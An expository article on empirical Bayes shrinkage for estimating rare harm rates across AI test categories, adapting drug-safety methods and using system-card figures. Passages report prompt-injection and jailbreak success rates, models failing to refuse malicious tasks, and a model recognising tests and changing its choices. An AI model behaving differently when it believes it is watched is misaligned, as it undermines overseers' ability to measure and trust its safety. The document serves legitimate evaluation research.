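# Empirical Bayes Shrinkage for Detecting Rare Harms Across Many Categories Before an AI Model Is Released

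## Many harm categories, few recorded harms

Empirical Bayes shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating many related rates at once when there is little data on each. It moves each estimate toward a common mean, moving it further when fewer observations support it. Statisticians have used it since the late 1990s to search reports of drug side effects. Developers face a similar problem when they test an AI model before release, because the tests cover many kinds of harm and find few instances of most.

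A harm battery is a set of test prompts sorted into harm categories. The developer runs the model on the prompts, and a grader, who may be a person or another model, decides whether each output is harmful. *AILuminate* (2025), a public battery from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories grouped into physical, nonphysical and contextual classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 16 policy areas in seven languages. The bare model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, compared with 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where standing safety instructions precede every conversation.

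Overall figures like these can hide a problem in one category. The bare Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to a single domain, illegal substances. Testers therefore want a rate for each category, but the intervals for those rates can be hard to interpret. On child safety prompts, the card lists the bare Fable 5.1 as 99.90% harmless, plus or minus 0.15 points, which puts the top of the interval above 100%. It lists Opus 5 as 100% harmless, with no interval.

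The rate also depends on the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A rate from a harm battery reflects that battery's prompts, and it means little without a comparison, such as an earlier model's rate on the same prompts.

### An example battery

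Suppose a battery has 40 categories with 1,000 prompts each, and the model answers every prompt once. Each category then has an exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) of 1,000 graded outputs. If the comparison rate is 0.2%, the expected count, E, is the number of harmful outputs expected in a category at that rate, here 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. An additional variant category with only 125 prompts, perhaps because experts have to write them by hand, would have an expected count of 0.25.

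The harm ratio is a category's true harm rate divided by the comparison rate. The tester estimates it by dividing the observed count of harmful outputs by the expected count, E. If the tester expected two harmful outputs and observed six, the estimate is 3.

If every output in a category carries the same small chance of harm, independently of the others, the count of harmful outputs closely follows a Poisson distribution. For a mean of μ, the probability of seeing exactly x harmful outputs is

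P(x) = μˣ e^(−μ) / x!

With a mean of 2, the chance of seeing none is 13.5%, and the chance of seeing five or more is 5.3%. Suppose all 40 categories sit exactly at the comparison rate. The tester should still expect about five of them to show no harm and about two to show five or more harmful outputs. A ranking by raw rate would run from 0% to 0.5% or higher, and every difference in it would be luck. (Near-duplicate prompts make this worse. A model that fails one of them will tend to fail the rest, and the counts then scatter more widely than the formula allows.)

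The problem is worse in the 125-prompt category. If its true rate equals the comparison rate, 78% of runs will record no harmful outputs. A single harmful output gives a raw rate of 0.8% and an estimated harm ratio of 4, so no estimate between 0 and 4 is possible. Even if the true rate were four times the comparison rate, 37% of runs would record no harmful outputs.

### What a count of zero can rule out

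When testing finds no harmful outputs in a category, the raw rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs among n outputs is e^(−nr), where r is the true rate. That chance falls to 5% when nr is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Zero harms in 1,000 outputs is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 0.3%, one and a half times the comparison rate. With only 125 outputs, the limit rises to 2.4%, twelve times the comparison rate. A tester needs 1,500 clean outputs in the category to lower the limit to the comparison rate, and 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000. An entry of 100% harmless, like the one for Opus 5 on child safety, is hard to interpret until the reader knows how many prompts it is based on.

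### Separate, pooled and partly pooled estimates

More prompts would help, but good prompts and reliable grading are expensive, and results from the other categories may already provide useful information. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in language model benchmarks that cover many topics. A separate estimate for each topic is right on average but very noisy when the topic has few questions. A prediction from the other topics is less noisy, but it is biased when the topic differs from them.

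In a harm battery, the simplest prediction of this kind is one pooled rate for all categories. Suppose there are 40 categories with 1,000 outputs each, and 39 of them produce two harmful outputs each while the last produces eight. The pooled rate is 86 in 40,000, or 0.215%. The last category's rate is four times that of the others, but it raises the pooled rate by only 0.015 percentage points.

Partial pooling gives each category a weighted average of its own rate and the common one. In the estimator that Fogliato and colleagues test, the weights depend on the sampling noise in the category's own figure and on how much the categories' true rates differ from the common prediction. Small categories have noisier figures, so their estimates draw more on the other categories, which is called borrowing strength. The variance of the counts gives a rough guide to how much to borrow. Poisson counts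 with a mean of 2 also have a variance of 2. If the 40 counts in the example had a variance of 6, chance would explain 2 of it and real differences the other 4, so each category's own figure would get a weight of 4/6.

Partial pooling lowers total error because the highest and lowest raw rates in any such table are extreme partly by chance. Moving all the rates toward the middle removes some of that noise. It also adds bias, since some categories really are different, but the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias when the weights match the real spread of rates across categories.

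In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more averages with normally distributed noise, their shrinkage estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used a version of it to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's first 45 at-bats. Based on the data, the estimator shrank each player's distance from the group mean to about a fifth of its original size, on the paper's transformed scale. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

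Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose because he was an unusually good hitter and would be a difficult test of the method. He batted .400 at the start of the season and .346 from then on. His shrunken estimate was .290, which was too low by slightly more than his early average was too high. The theorem allows a much worse result for a single player. Efron and Morris calculated that, in the worst case, the expected squared error of his shrunken estimate could be 4.6 times that of his unshrunken average.

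This matters more in a harm battery than in baseball, because the tester is looking for the few categories that, like Clemente, are far from the rest. Total squared error gives no extra weight to mistakes about those categories, so a method can have a much lower total error than its alternatives and still underestimate the one harm that should have stopped a release.

### Prior and posterior

The James–Stein theorem assumes normally distributed noise, but counts near zero are far from normal. For such counts, Bayes' theorem determines how far to move each estimate. A prior distribution describes how harm ratios vary among categories, and updating it with one category's count gives a posterior distribution, which describes the ratios that are still plausible for that category.

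A deliberately crude prior might assign a harm ratio of 1 to 90% of categories and a ratio of 4 to the other 10%. If a category with 1,000 prompts then produces five harmful outputs, the Poisson probability of that count is 3.6% at a ratio of 1 (2 expected) and 9.2% at a ratio of 4 (8 expected). Multiplying by the prior shares gives 0.9 × 3.6% = 3.2% and 0.1 × 9.2% = 0.9%. The ratio of 4 accounts for 22% of the total, which is its posterior probability. The posterior mean ratio is 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 4 = 1.66, well below the raw ratio of 2.5.

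The same steps give the other rows here:

| Harmful outputs | Prompts | Raw harm ratio | Posterior probability of a ratio of 4 | Posterior mean ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1,000 | 4 | 95% | 3.84 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 22% | 1.66 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 125 | 4 | 17% | 1.52 |
| 0 | 125 | 0 | 5% | 1.15 |

Eight harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts and one in 125 both give a raw rate of 0.8%. Eight are nearly enough to show that the category has a high ratio, but one only raises the probability of a high ratio from 10% to 17%. Finding no harmful outputs in 125 prompts halves the probability of a high ratio, which is far from enough to clear the category.

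Priors used in practice are smoother than this one. Drug safety studies usually use a gamma distribution or a mixture of them, which together with Poisson counts makes a gamma-Poisson model. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example with one report of a side effect where the expected count was 0.01. The raw observed-to-expected ratio is 100, but under a gamma prior with a mean of 1, the posterior mean is about 2.94.

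### Where the prior comes from

The 10% in the crude prior was made up, and the results depend on it. Empirical Bayes instead estimates the prior from the same set of categories. The analyst looks for the prior that makes all the observed counts together most probable, then uses it to compute a posterior for each category.

A hierarchical Bayesian model also treats the parameters of the prior as uncertain. It gives them a prior of their own and averages the final estimates over all their plausible values. Fitting it takes more computing time. One such model for drug reports, which Tan and colleagues review, needs long random simulations. But its intervals include uncertainty about the prior, whereas basic empirical Bayes treats its estimated prior as exact. The difference hardly matters with a million cells. With 40 categories, of which perhaps four have raised rates, the true share of raised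 rates could easily be 5% or 20%, and intervals that leave out this uncertainty will tend to be too narrow.

In their simplest form, both approaches assume exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the tester has no reason to expect a higher rate in one category than in another. Shuffling the 40 labels would then lose no information that bears on the estimates. The true rates can still differ. This assumption is easily violated, for example when the tester knows that an earlier version of the model did badly on illegal substances. Using a common mean for all 40 categories ignores that knowledge.

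### From drug reports to harm batteries

Drug safety statisticians turned to shrinkage to analyze a table much larger than any harm battery. Regulators collect spontaneous reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and count how often each drug appears with each adverse event. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), William DuMouchel screened such a table from the US Food and Drug Administration, with 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events, or about 1.3 million combinations. The counts added up to 4.9 million, but most cells in tables of this kind hold a 0 or a 1. DuMouchel calculated an expected count for each cell, compared several ways of ranking how far the actual counts were from the expected ones, and recommended a ranking based on an empirical Bayes model.

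The agency now uses a model developed from that one in routine surveillance. An FDA white paper explains that raw ratios are inadequate because a single report of a rare combination can make the observed count 10,000 times the expected count. After shrinkage, the score is near 1.

A harm battery has a clear advantage over these databases because the tester knows the exposure exactly, while the databases hold little information on how many people took a drug. However, 40 categories are a small sample from which to learn a prior.

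Both fields risk false alarms and missed harms. A false alarm is a flag on a category whose true harm rate is not above the comparison rate. It takes time to review, and it may delay a release or push the developer into making the model refuse harmless requests. A missed harm reaches users. With raw counts, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more harms. Suppose the tester flags every 1,000-prompt category with five or more harmful outputs. If all 40 categories sit at the comparison rate, about two will raise false alarms because there are so many comparisons, yet the rule would miss a category with double the comparison rate 63% of the time. A threshold of seven cuts false alarms to about one in every five or six runs of the battery, but it misses the doubled rate 89% of the time. Shrinkage changes which categories get flagged, mainly by discounting one or two harmful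 outputs in a small category. This is an improvement only if most of the flags it removes were false.

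## Choosing what to count and what to compare it with

A shrinkage model needs the exposure, the observed count of harmful outputs and the expected count for each category. The tester has to settle all three before fitting the model. Fitting mostly doesn't correct mistakes made at this stage, because they tend to affect many categories in the same way and the model uses data from other categories to estimate each one.

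### What developers publish

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how far an outsider could get with one. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover newer models from November.)

Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas but gives separate rates for only a few of them, including child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. It gives no separate rate for illegal substances, the area that accounts for most of the decline from Opus 5. Election prompts have their own benchmark. A chart shows results for longer conversations by area, but Anthropic grades each area against its own rubric and warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

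Most of these rates come with a margin of error but no count. A reader who knows the formula for the margin can estimate the count from it, and the election results provide a way to check the formula. The model gave harmless responses to 99.67% of 300 harmful election prompts, which means it failed once, and the published margin of 0.66 points matches the usual 95% interval for one failure in 300. If the other margins were calculated the same way, a harmful rate p with a margin m implies about p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)² independent outputs. The table applies this formula to the bare Fable 5.1 and compares it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.

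| Area | Harmful rate, Fable 5.1 | Harmful rate, Fable 5 | Implied outputs | Implied harmful outputs | Raw harm ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety | 0.10% | 0% | 1,700 | 2 | undefined |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 0.66% | 2,300 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Disordered eating | 4.31% | 2.12% | 1,700 | 74 | 2.0 |
| Elections | 0.33% | 0% | 300 (published) | 1 | undefined |

Two of the four ratios are undefined because Fable 5 produced no harmful outputs in those categories, and four categories are far too few to estimate a prior from. The reconstruction is also unreliable, because when applied to the overall rates, the same formula implies about 28,000 independent outputs for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai but 3,600 for the bare model. Perhaps Anthropic ran the bare model fewer times, or its failures came in clusters, which would widen the margin.

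OpenAI reports the share of safe responses by category, with a separate set of six categories for users under 18. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. For image inputs, it reports a statistically insignificant decline on hate content. A reader needs the number of prompts to judge how large a decline that test could have missed.

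An outsider could not fit a useful shrinkage model to Anthropic's 16 areas, though Anthropic presumably could. Outsiders could too if Anthropic also published, for each area, the number of distinct prompts, the number of outputs per prompt, the number of harmful outputs from the new model and from the comparison model, and the grader's error rates.

### Comparing with the previous model

The most natural comparison is with the previous model's rate in each category, measured on the same prompts. Difficult prompts and strict rubrics affect both models, so much of their influence cancels in the ratio. Most harm ratios should then be near 1, even when the underlying rates differ a hundredfold between categories, which makes it more reasonable to use data from one category to estimate the ratio in another.

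The harm ratio can depend heavily on which previous model is the baseline. Anthropic gave its models 112 malicious tasks to carry out on a computer. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, failed to refuse 16 of them. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, also failed to refuse 16, which makes the ratio 1. Opus 5 failed to refuse an average of seven across runs with and without extended reasoning, which makes the ratio 2.3. On malicious coding requests, however, Opus 5 did worst, failing to refuse 16.4% of the time, compared with 9.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 9.3% for Mythos 5. Testers should choose the baseline before they see the results, because choosing it afterward can let them make the new model look better or worse.

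The tester should also rerun the old model instead of copying its rates from an earlier report. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores to routine updates to its evaluations, and OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

Rerunning does not remove bias caused by how testers choose prompts. OpenAI generated its fixed jailbreak set by having attacker models try to break earlier GPT models, so it expects those models to score worse on the set. The same problem affects the testing company Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Models targeted in Gray Swan's attack competitions typically do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. If a tester uses a targeted model as the baseline,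 E will be too high and the new model's harm ratios too low.

The old model's count is also noisy. Suppose the old model produced two harmful outputs in 1,000 and the new one produced six. If the expected count, E, were exactly 2, six or more would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time. But if the two models are equally safe, each of the eight harmful outputs is equally likely to have come from either, and the chance that at least six came from the new one is 14.5%. Treating E as exact makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it understates this chance by a factor of almost nine.

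More runs of the old model help. If it produced 20 harmful outputs in 10,000 independent tries, the 14.5% would fall to 2.6%. More runs would also give values to some of the undefined ratios in the table. Where the old model still produces no harmful outputs, the tester can use a shrunken estimate of its rate, which is low but not zero.

### Comparing with a maximum acceptable rate

A comparison with the old model cannot reveal a harm that both models share. To detect such a harm, the tester needs a maximum acceptable rate for each category and calculates E as the exposure multiplied by that rate.

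For severe harms, the maximum rate may be very low. If it is one in 10,000, a category with 1,000 outputs has an expected count of 0.1, so a single harmful output gives a raw ratio of 10. But a category whose true rate is exactly the maximum would produce at least one harmful output in 9.5% of runs.

Borrowing strength across categories also makes less sense with ratios of rates to limits. A category may have a low ratio because the model is safe or because someone set a generous limit, and neither reason helps much in predicting the ratio in another category. A sensible compromise is to fit the shrinkage model to the ratios of the new model's rates to the old model's, convert the shrunken ratios back into rates, and check those rates against the limits.

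### The product used in drug tables

Drug safety statisticians usually lack both comparisons, since they do not know how many people took each drug. They compute the expected count from the table of reports itself. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, give the usual estimate for adverse event i and drug j:

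Eᵢⱼ = (total reports of event i × total reports of drug j) / all reports

If a drug accounts for 1% of all reports and has no connection to an event, it should account for about 1% of that event's reports.

A tester could apply the same formula to a table with harm categories as rows and models as columns. Suppose the old model produced two harmful outputs in each of 40 categories, with 1,000 outputs per category. The new model, tested on the same prompts, also produced two in each of 39 categories but 20 in the last. Compared directly with the old model, the new model has a harm ratio of 10 in that last category. The formula instead multiplies the category's total of 22 by the new model's total of 98 and divides by the grand total of 178. This gives an expected count of 12.1, so the ratio is only 20 / 12.1 = 1.65.

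The ratio is low because the 20 harmful outputs count toward both the row total and the column total, which raises the baseline for their own cell. If the new model had produced 100 harmful outputs in that category, 50 times as many as the old one, the ratio would have been even lower, at 1.42. The other 39 categories get ratios slightly below 1, as if the new model had improved in them.

The product also hides any general decline. If the new model produces four harmful outputs in every category, the expected count in each is 6 × 160 / 240 = 4, so every ratio is 1.

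In a drug database the distortion is usually much smaller, because one combination of drug and event makes up a tiny part of its row and column. Tan and colleagues use a dataset of about 64 million reports, with a column for each of six cholesterol drugs and one for all other drugs. In a battery with two models, each column holds about half the table.

Tan and colleagues propose a different estimator of the baseline and prove that it has a lower mean squared error than existing ones in certain settings. Their model has a reference column for other drugs and a reference row for other adverse events, and it assumes that no cell in either contains a real signal. If baseline counts are the product of a row effect and a column effect, those reference cells are enough to find the expected count anywhere else:

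Eᵢⱼ = (event i in the reference column × drug j in the reference row) / the cell where the two references meet

In the battery example, the old model can serve as the reference column and the other 39 categories combined as the reference row. The expected count for the last category is then 2 × 78 / 78 = 2. The ratio is 10 again because the harm no longer raises its own baseline.

This depends on choosing the right references. The example assumes that the tester knew which 39 categories had not changed. If harm had doubled in all of them, the reference row would have doubled too, and the estimator would have missed the general increase just as the product did. The reference cells also need large counts, which are easy to get from millions of drug reports but hard to get from two harmful outputs.

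Testers running a harm battery rarely need either formula, because they know the exposure. They can calculate E by multiplying the old model's rate by the new model's exposure. The new model's harmful outputs cannot affect this E, so comparing against it reveals declines across all categories as well as in particular ones. The formulas become useful when exposures are missing, as they would be for user complaints after release.

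In drug data, Tan and colleagues distinguish a count that happens to be zero from a structural zero, where a drug and an event cannot occur together. A harm battery can contain structural zeros too. For example, a text-only model cannot produce an illegal image. Including such a category as a zero count would lower the common mean and make the model look safer in other categories, so the tester should leave it out.

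### Grader errors

The calculations so far have treated every flagged output as harmful and every other output as harmless. But graders sometimes flag harmless outputs and miss harmful ones, and when harm is rare, the false flags can outnumber the correct ones.

Suppose 1,000 outputs include two real harms. The grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 harmful outputs and 0.005 × 998 = 5.0 harmless ones, or about 6.8 in total. If the new model triples the number of real harms to six, the grader flags 5.4 harmful outputs and 5.0 harmless ones on average, or about 10.4 in total, so the reported count rises by a factor of only 1.5.

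Shrinkage cannot remove this error, because all categories share it. If the comparison is the old model, scored by the same grader, the false flags push every raw ratio toward 1 before the fitting starts. If the comparison is a maximum acceptable rate of 0.2%, a category exactly at the maximum has a raw ratio of 6.8 / 2 = 3.4. Similar categories show about the same excess, so their common mean is also about 3.4, and moving the estimates toward it does not remove the excess.

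There is a standard correction for a grader with known error rates. If s is the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With 6.8 flags in 1,000 outputs, this gives (0.0068 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.002, which is the right answer.

The correction works on average but is unreliable for a single category. A reported count with a mean of 6.8 will be four or lower in about 19% of runs, and the corrected rate is then negative. It is better to leave the count uncorrected and include the flagging errors in the statistical model. With 1,000 outputs and an expected count of 2, the reported count has a mean of 5 + 1.79 × the harm ratio, where 5 is the number of false flags expected even if the AI model never caused harm. Fitting the ratio within this formula keeps the estimate from going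 below zero.

Both approaches need an accurate value of f. If the tester assumes 0.5% and the true figure is 0.7%, the average corrected rate comes out at about 0.4% instead of 0.2%. To measure an f of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the tester would need about 19,000 outputs already known to be harmless.

It is usually cheaper to have experts recheck every flagged output, since there are only about seven in this category. If they remove all the false flags, the average count is 1.8 before the change and 5.4 after it, and the ratio is 3 again. Missed harms still lower both counts, but by the same proportion, so they don't affect the ratio. They would affect it if the new model's harms were harder to spot than the old model's, and in either case they lower any rate that the tester compares with a fixed maximum.

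Error rates may also differ between categories. Anthropic describes its grading of single harmful requests as deliberately conservative. In one case, the AI model refused to name an injection dose but then described ways to make an injection safer. Many responses of this kind were flagged for their procedural detail, although many of them discouraged drug use. Whether those flags are errors depends on the definition of harm. If the tester counts them as errors, the illegal substances category has a higher false flag rate than most, and a statistical model that uses one value of f for every category will attribute part of that difference to real harm.

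### Several outputs from one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful output on one run and a harmless one on the next. Testers who generate only one output per prompt will miss some prompts that can produce harmful outputs. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful output on each run, a single run has a 90% chance of producing none, and five runs have a 59% chance.

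Repeated outputs are also cheap, since nobody has to write a new prompt. But they are correlated, because a prompt that gets past the model once is more likely to do so again. If the tester has k outputs from each of m prompts and the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is ρ, the effective number of independent outputs is

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 200 prompts, five outputs each and a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 outputs are equivalent to 1,000 / 3.4, or about 294, independent outputs. The expected count at a 0.2% rate falls from 2 to about 0.6. Extra repeats add little, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 200 / 0.6 = 333 independent outputs. If a tester enters the full 1,000, the shrinkage estimate gives far too much weight to the category's own data. A rough fix is to divide both the observed and the expected count by 3.4 before fitting. More complex models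 estimate the correlation from the data.

Published tests use many repeats. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each. If the correlation were 0.6 there too, those 610 tests would give as much information as about 95 independent ones. Anthropic's new test of influence operations generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios, and under the same assumption those 160 conversations would give as much information as 25 independent ones.

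Clusters can reverse a comparison. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. It succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning (about five of 2,800) and 0.07% against Fable 5.1 (about two). But Opus 5's successes all came from one scenario, while Fable 5.1's came from two. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer when we count attempts but slightly worse when we count scenarios. The numbers are too small to show which model is safer, and this would be easy to overlook if we used 2,800 as the exposure.

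The figure of 294 applies when the tester wants to know about a whole category and the 200 prompts are a sample from it. If the question is only about those 200 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the 1,000 outputs carry more information than 1,000 outputs from randomly drawn prompts would. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat the prompts as a fixed set in this way in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They give each prompt its own probability of a harmful output, with a beta prior. If a prompt produces r harmful outputs in n tries and the prior has parameters α and β, the posterior mean is (α + r) / (α + β + n).

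Longjohn and colleagues use an independent prior for each prompt, so the choice of prior needs care when harms are rare. Under a flat prior, with α and β both equal to 1, a prompt with five clean outputs has a posterior mean of 1/7, or 14%. A category of 200 such prompts would then have an estimated harmful rate of 14%, despite producing no harmful output in 1,000 tries. The prior has to be concentrated near zero, and one way to achieve this is to estimate it from all the prompts together. Longjohn and colleagues also assume a judge that always gives the same output the same label. Such a judge can still be wrong, and repeated sampling will not correct its errors.

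### Test rates and rates in use

Even with a perfect grader and thousands of distinct prompts, a battery does not measure how often a model causes harm in use, because that also depends on how often users send each kind of prompt. If a model gives harmful outputs to 2% of a category's test prompts, and one real message in 100,000 resembles those prompts, the category produces about two harmful outputs in every 10 million messages. The battery estimates only the 2%, which may be wrong for real messages of that kind because testers look for difficult prompts.

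For attacks, the rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Any of these could be the category's rate, depending on whether the tester measures exposure in attempts or attackers, so the tester has to use the same unit for the observed and expected counts.

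Products also add safeguards that many of these tests leave out. The standing instructions on claude.ai alone reduced Fable 5.1's overall harmful rate by a factor of 11. The factor was about 8 for disordered eating and 5 for child safety, although the child safety figure is based on very few failures. Because the reduction varies so much by category, a tester can't use a single factor to convert the bare model's rates into rates for the product, and the category that ranks first in testing may not rank first in use.

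Harm ratios avoid some of these problems, since both models face the same artificial prompts. But the ratio can mislead if the new model is better at recognizing a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic looked for such recognition in transcripts from its automated behavioral audits. In 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found strong signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior. If recognizing a test makes the model more careful, the newer model's harm ratios will fall across the whole battery, even if users see no improvement.

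## Calculating shrunken estimates with the gamma-Poisson model

The tester can calculate shrunken harm ratios from each category's observed count n and expected count E with a few lines of algebra. The gamma-Poisson model assumes that n follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ, where λ is the category's harm ratio, and that λ follows a gamma distribution across categories. The calculation treats E as exact, so the comparison model needs enough runs to make that roughly true.

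### A single gamma prior

A gamma distribution covers the positive numbers. With shape a and rate b, its density is

g(λ) = bᵃ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The mean is a/b and the variance is a/b².

Bayes' theorem multiplies this prior density by the Poisson probability of the observed count. Leaving out the factors that don't contain λ, the product is

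λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λⁿ e^(−Eλ) = λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+E)λ)

This has the form of another gamma density, so the posterior is Gamma(a + n, b + E). The tester just adds the harmful outputs to a and the expected count to b. The posterior mean is (a + n)/(b + E), which is also a weighted average of the raw ratio and the prior mean:

(a + n)/(b + E) = [E/(E + b)] × (n/E) + [b/(E + b)] × (a/b)

The raw ratio n/E gets the weight E/(E + b), which approaches 1 as the expected count E grows. The parameter b is a kind of expected count that measures how much information the prior contributes. When b exceeds E, the estimate moves more than halfway from the raw ratio to the prior mean. Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) interpret their equivalent parameter the same way in *Rgbp*, a paper on software for models of this type.

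Suppose the fitted prior is Gamma(2, 2), which has a mean of 1 and puts about 9% of harm ratios above 2. With b = 2 and a comparison rate of 0.2%, the prior has as much weight as 1,000 graded outputs. The table applies this prior to categories with 1,000 prompts (E = 2) and 125 prompts (E = 0.25). EB05 is the 5th percentile of the posterior distribution.

| Harmful outputs | Expected count | Raw harm ratio | Weight on raw ratio | Posterior mean | EB05 |
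| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.75 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 11% | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.16 |

Two of these categories have a raw ratio of 4. The model gives a 95% probability that the true ratio is above 1.36 for the category with eight harmful outputs, but only above 0.36 for the category with one. The second category could therefore easily be safer than the comparison. It also ranks below the category with five harmful outputs, whose raw ratio was only 2.5.

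### Fitting the prior

The tester never observes the harm ratios, so a and b have to come from the counts. Averaging the Poisson probability of a count over all possible harm ratios gives its marginal probability:

P(n) = ∫ [(Eλ)ⁿ e^(−Eλ) / n!] g(λ) dλ = [Eⁿ bᵃ / (n! Γ(a))] × ∫ λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+E)λ) dλ

The last integral equals Γ(a + n)/(b + E)^(a+n). Collecting the powers gives a negative binomial distribution:

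P(n) = [Γ(a + n) / (Γ(a) n!)] × [b/(b + E)]ᵃ × [E/(b + E)]ⁿ

In their review, Tan and colleagues print this formula with the exponents a and n exchanged, apparently by mistake. Tak and colleagues have them in the order derived here. With a Gamma(2, 2) prior and an expected count of 0.25, the derived formula gives the probability of no harmful outputs as (2/2.25)², or 79%. Exchanging the exponents gives (0.25/2.25)², or 1.2%, which is far too low when the tester expects only 0.25 harmful outputs. Anyone who writes fitting code from Tan and colleagues' version would get a wrong prior.

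To fit the prior, a computer multiplies P(n) across all the categories and searches for the a and b that make the product largest. Suppose the battery of 40 categories, each with an expected count of 2, produces these results:

| Harmful outputs in category | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of categories | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

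The best fit is Gamma(2, 2), to two decimal places. As a quick check, the counts have a variance of 4, and Poisson noise accounts for 2 of it. The other 2 is E² times the variance of the harm ratios, so the ratios have a variance of 0.5, which equals a/b² for Gamma(2, 2).

The ten clean categories have to stay in the calculation. If the tester dropped them and fitted the same formula to the rest, the average harm ratio would rise from 1 to 1.33. Drug safety software often leaves out zeros because there are so many of them, and corrects the likelihood to compensate. Even with that correction, leaving them out can change the fitted prior a great deal. Canida and Ihrie (2017), in *openEBGM*, fitted a prior with two gamma components to reports on dietary supplements. Without the zeros, the first component had a mean of about 8 and covered 6.5% of product-event pairs. With the zeros, it had a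 mean of about 0.9 and covered 46%. Leaving out the zeros cut the fitting time from more than five minutes to 2.6 seconds, but for 40 categories the time saved would be trivial.

### DuMouchel's two-component prior

A single gamma curve has to describe the ordinary categories and the few bad ones together. The model in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* uses a mixture of two gamma distributions instead:

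g(λ) = w × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

The gamma mixture prior has five parameters: a shape and a rate for each of its two components, and the share w that belongs to the first. Typically one component is concentrated near a ratio of 1 and describes most of the table, while the other describes the raised ratios.

After the tester observes a count, each component updates just as a single gamma prior does, to Gamma(α₁ + n, β₁ + E) and Gamma(α₂ + n, β₂ + E). The share also changes. If f₁(n) and f₂(n) are the negative binomial probabilities of the count under the two components, the posterior probability that the category belongs to the first is

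Qₙ = w f₁(n) / [w f₁(n) + (1 − w) f₂(n)]

This calculation follows the one for the crude prior in the first section but replaces each fixed ratio with a gamma distribution. Suppose 10% of categories come from a raised component, Gamma(4, 1), with mean 4, and the rest come from an ordinary component, Gamma(10, 10), with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.32. If a category has eight harmful outputs where the tester expected two, the probability of that count is 7.9% under the raised component (f₁) and 0.23% under the ordinary one (f₂), so the probability that the category belongs to the raised component (Qₙ) is 79%. The category's posterior mean is 4 if it belongs to the raised component and 1.5 if it belongs to the ordinary one, and the average weighted by these probabilities is 3.48.

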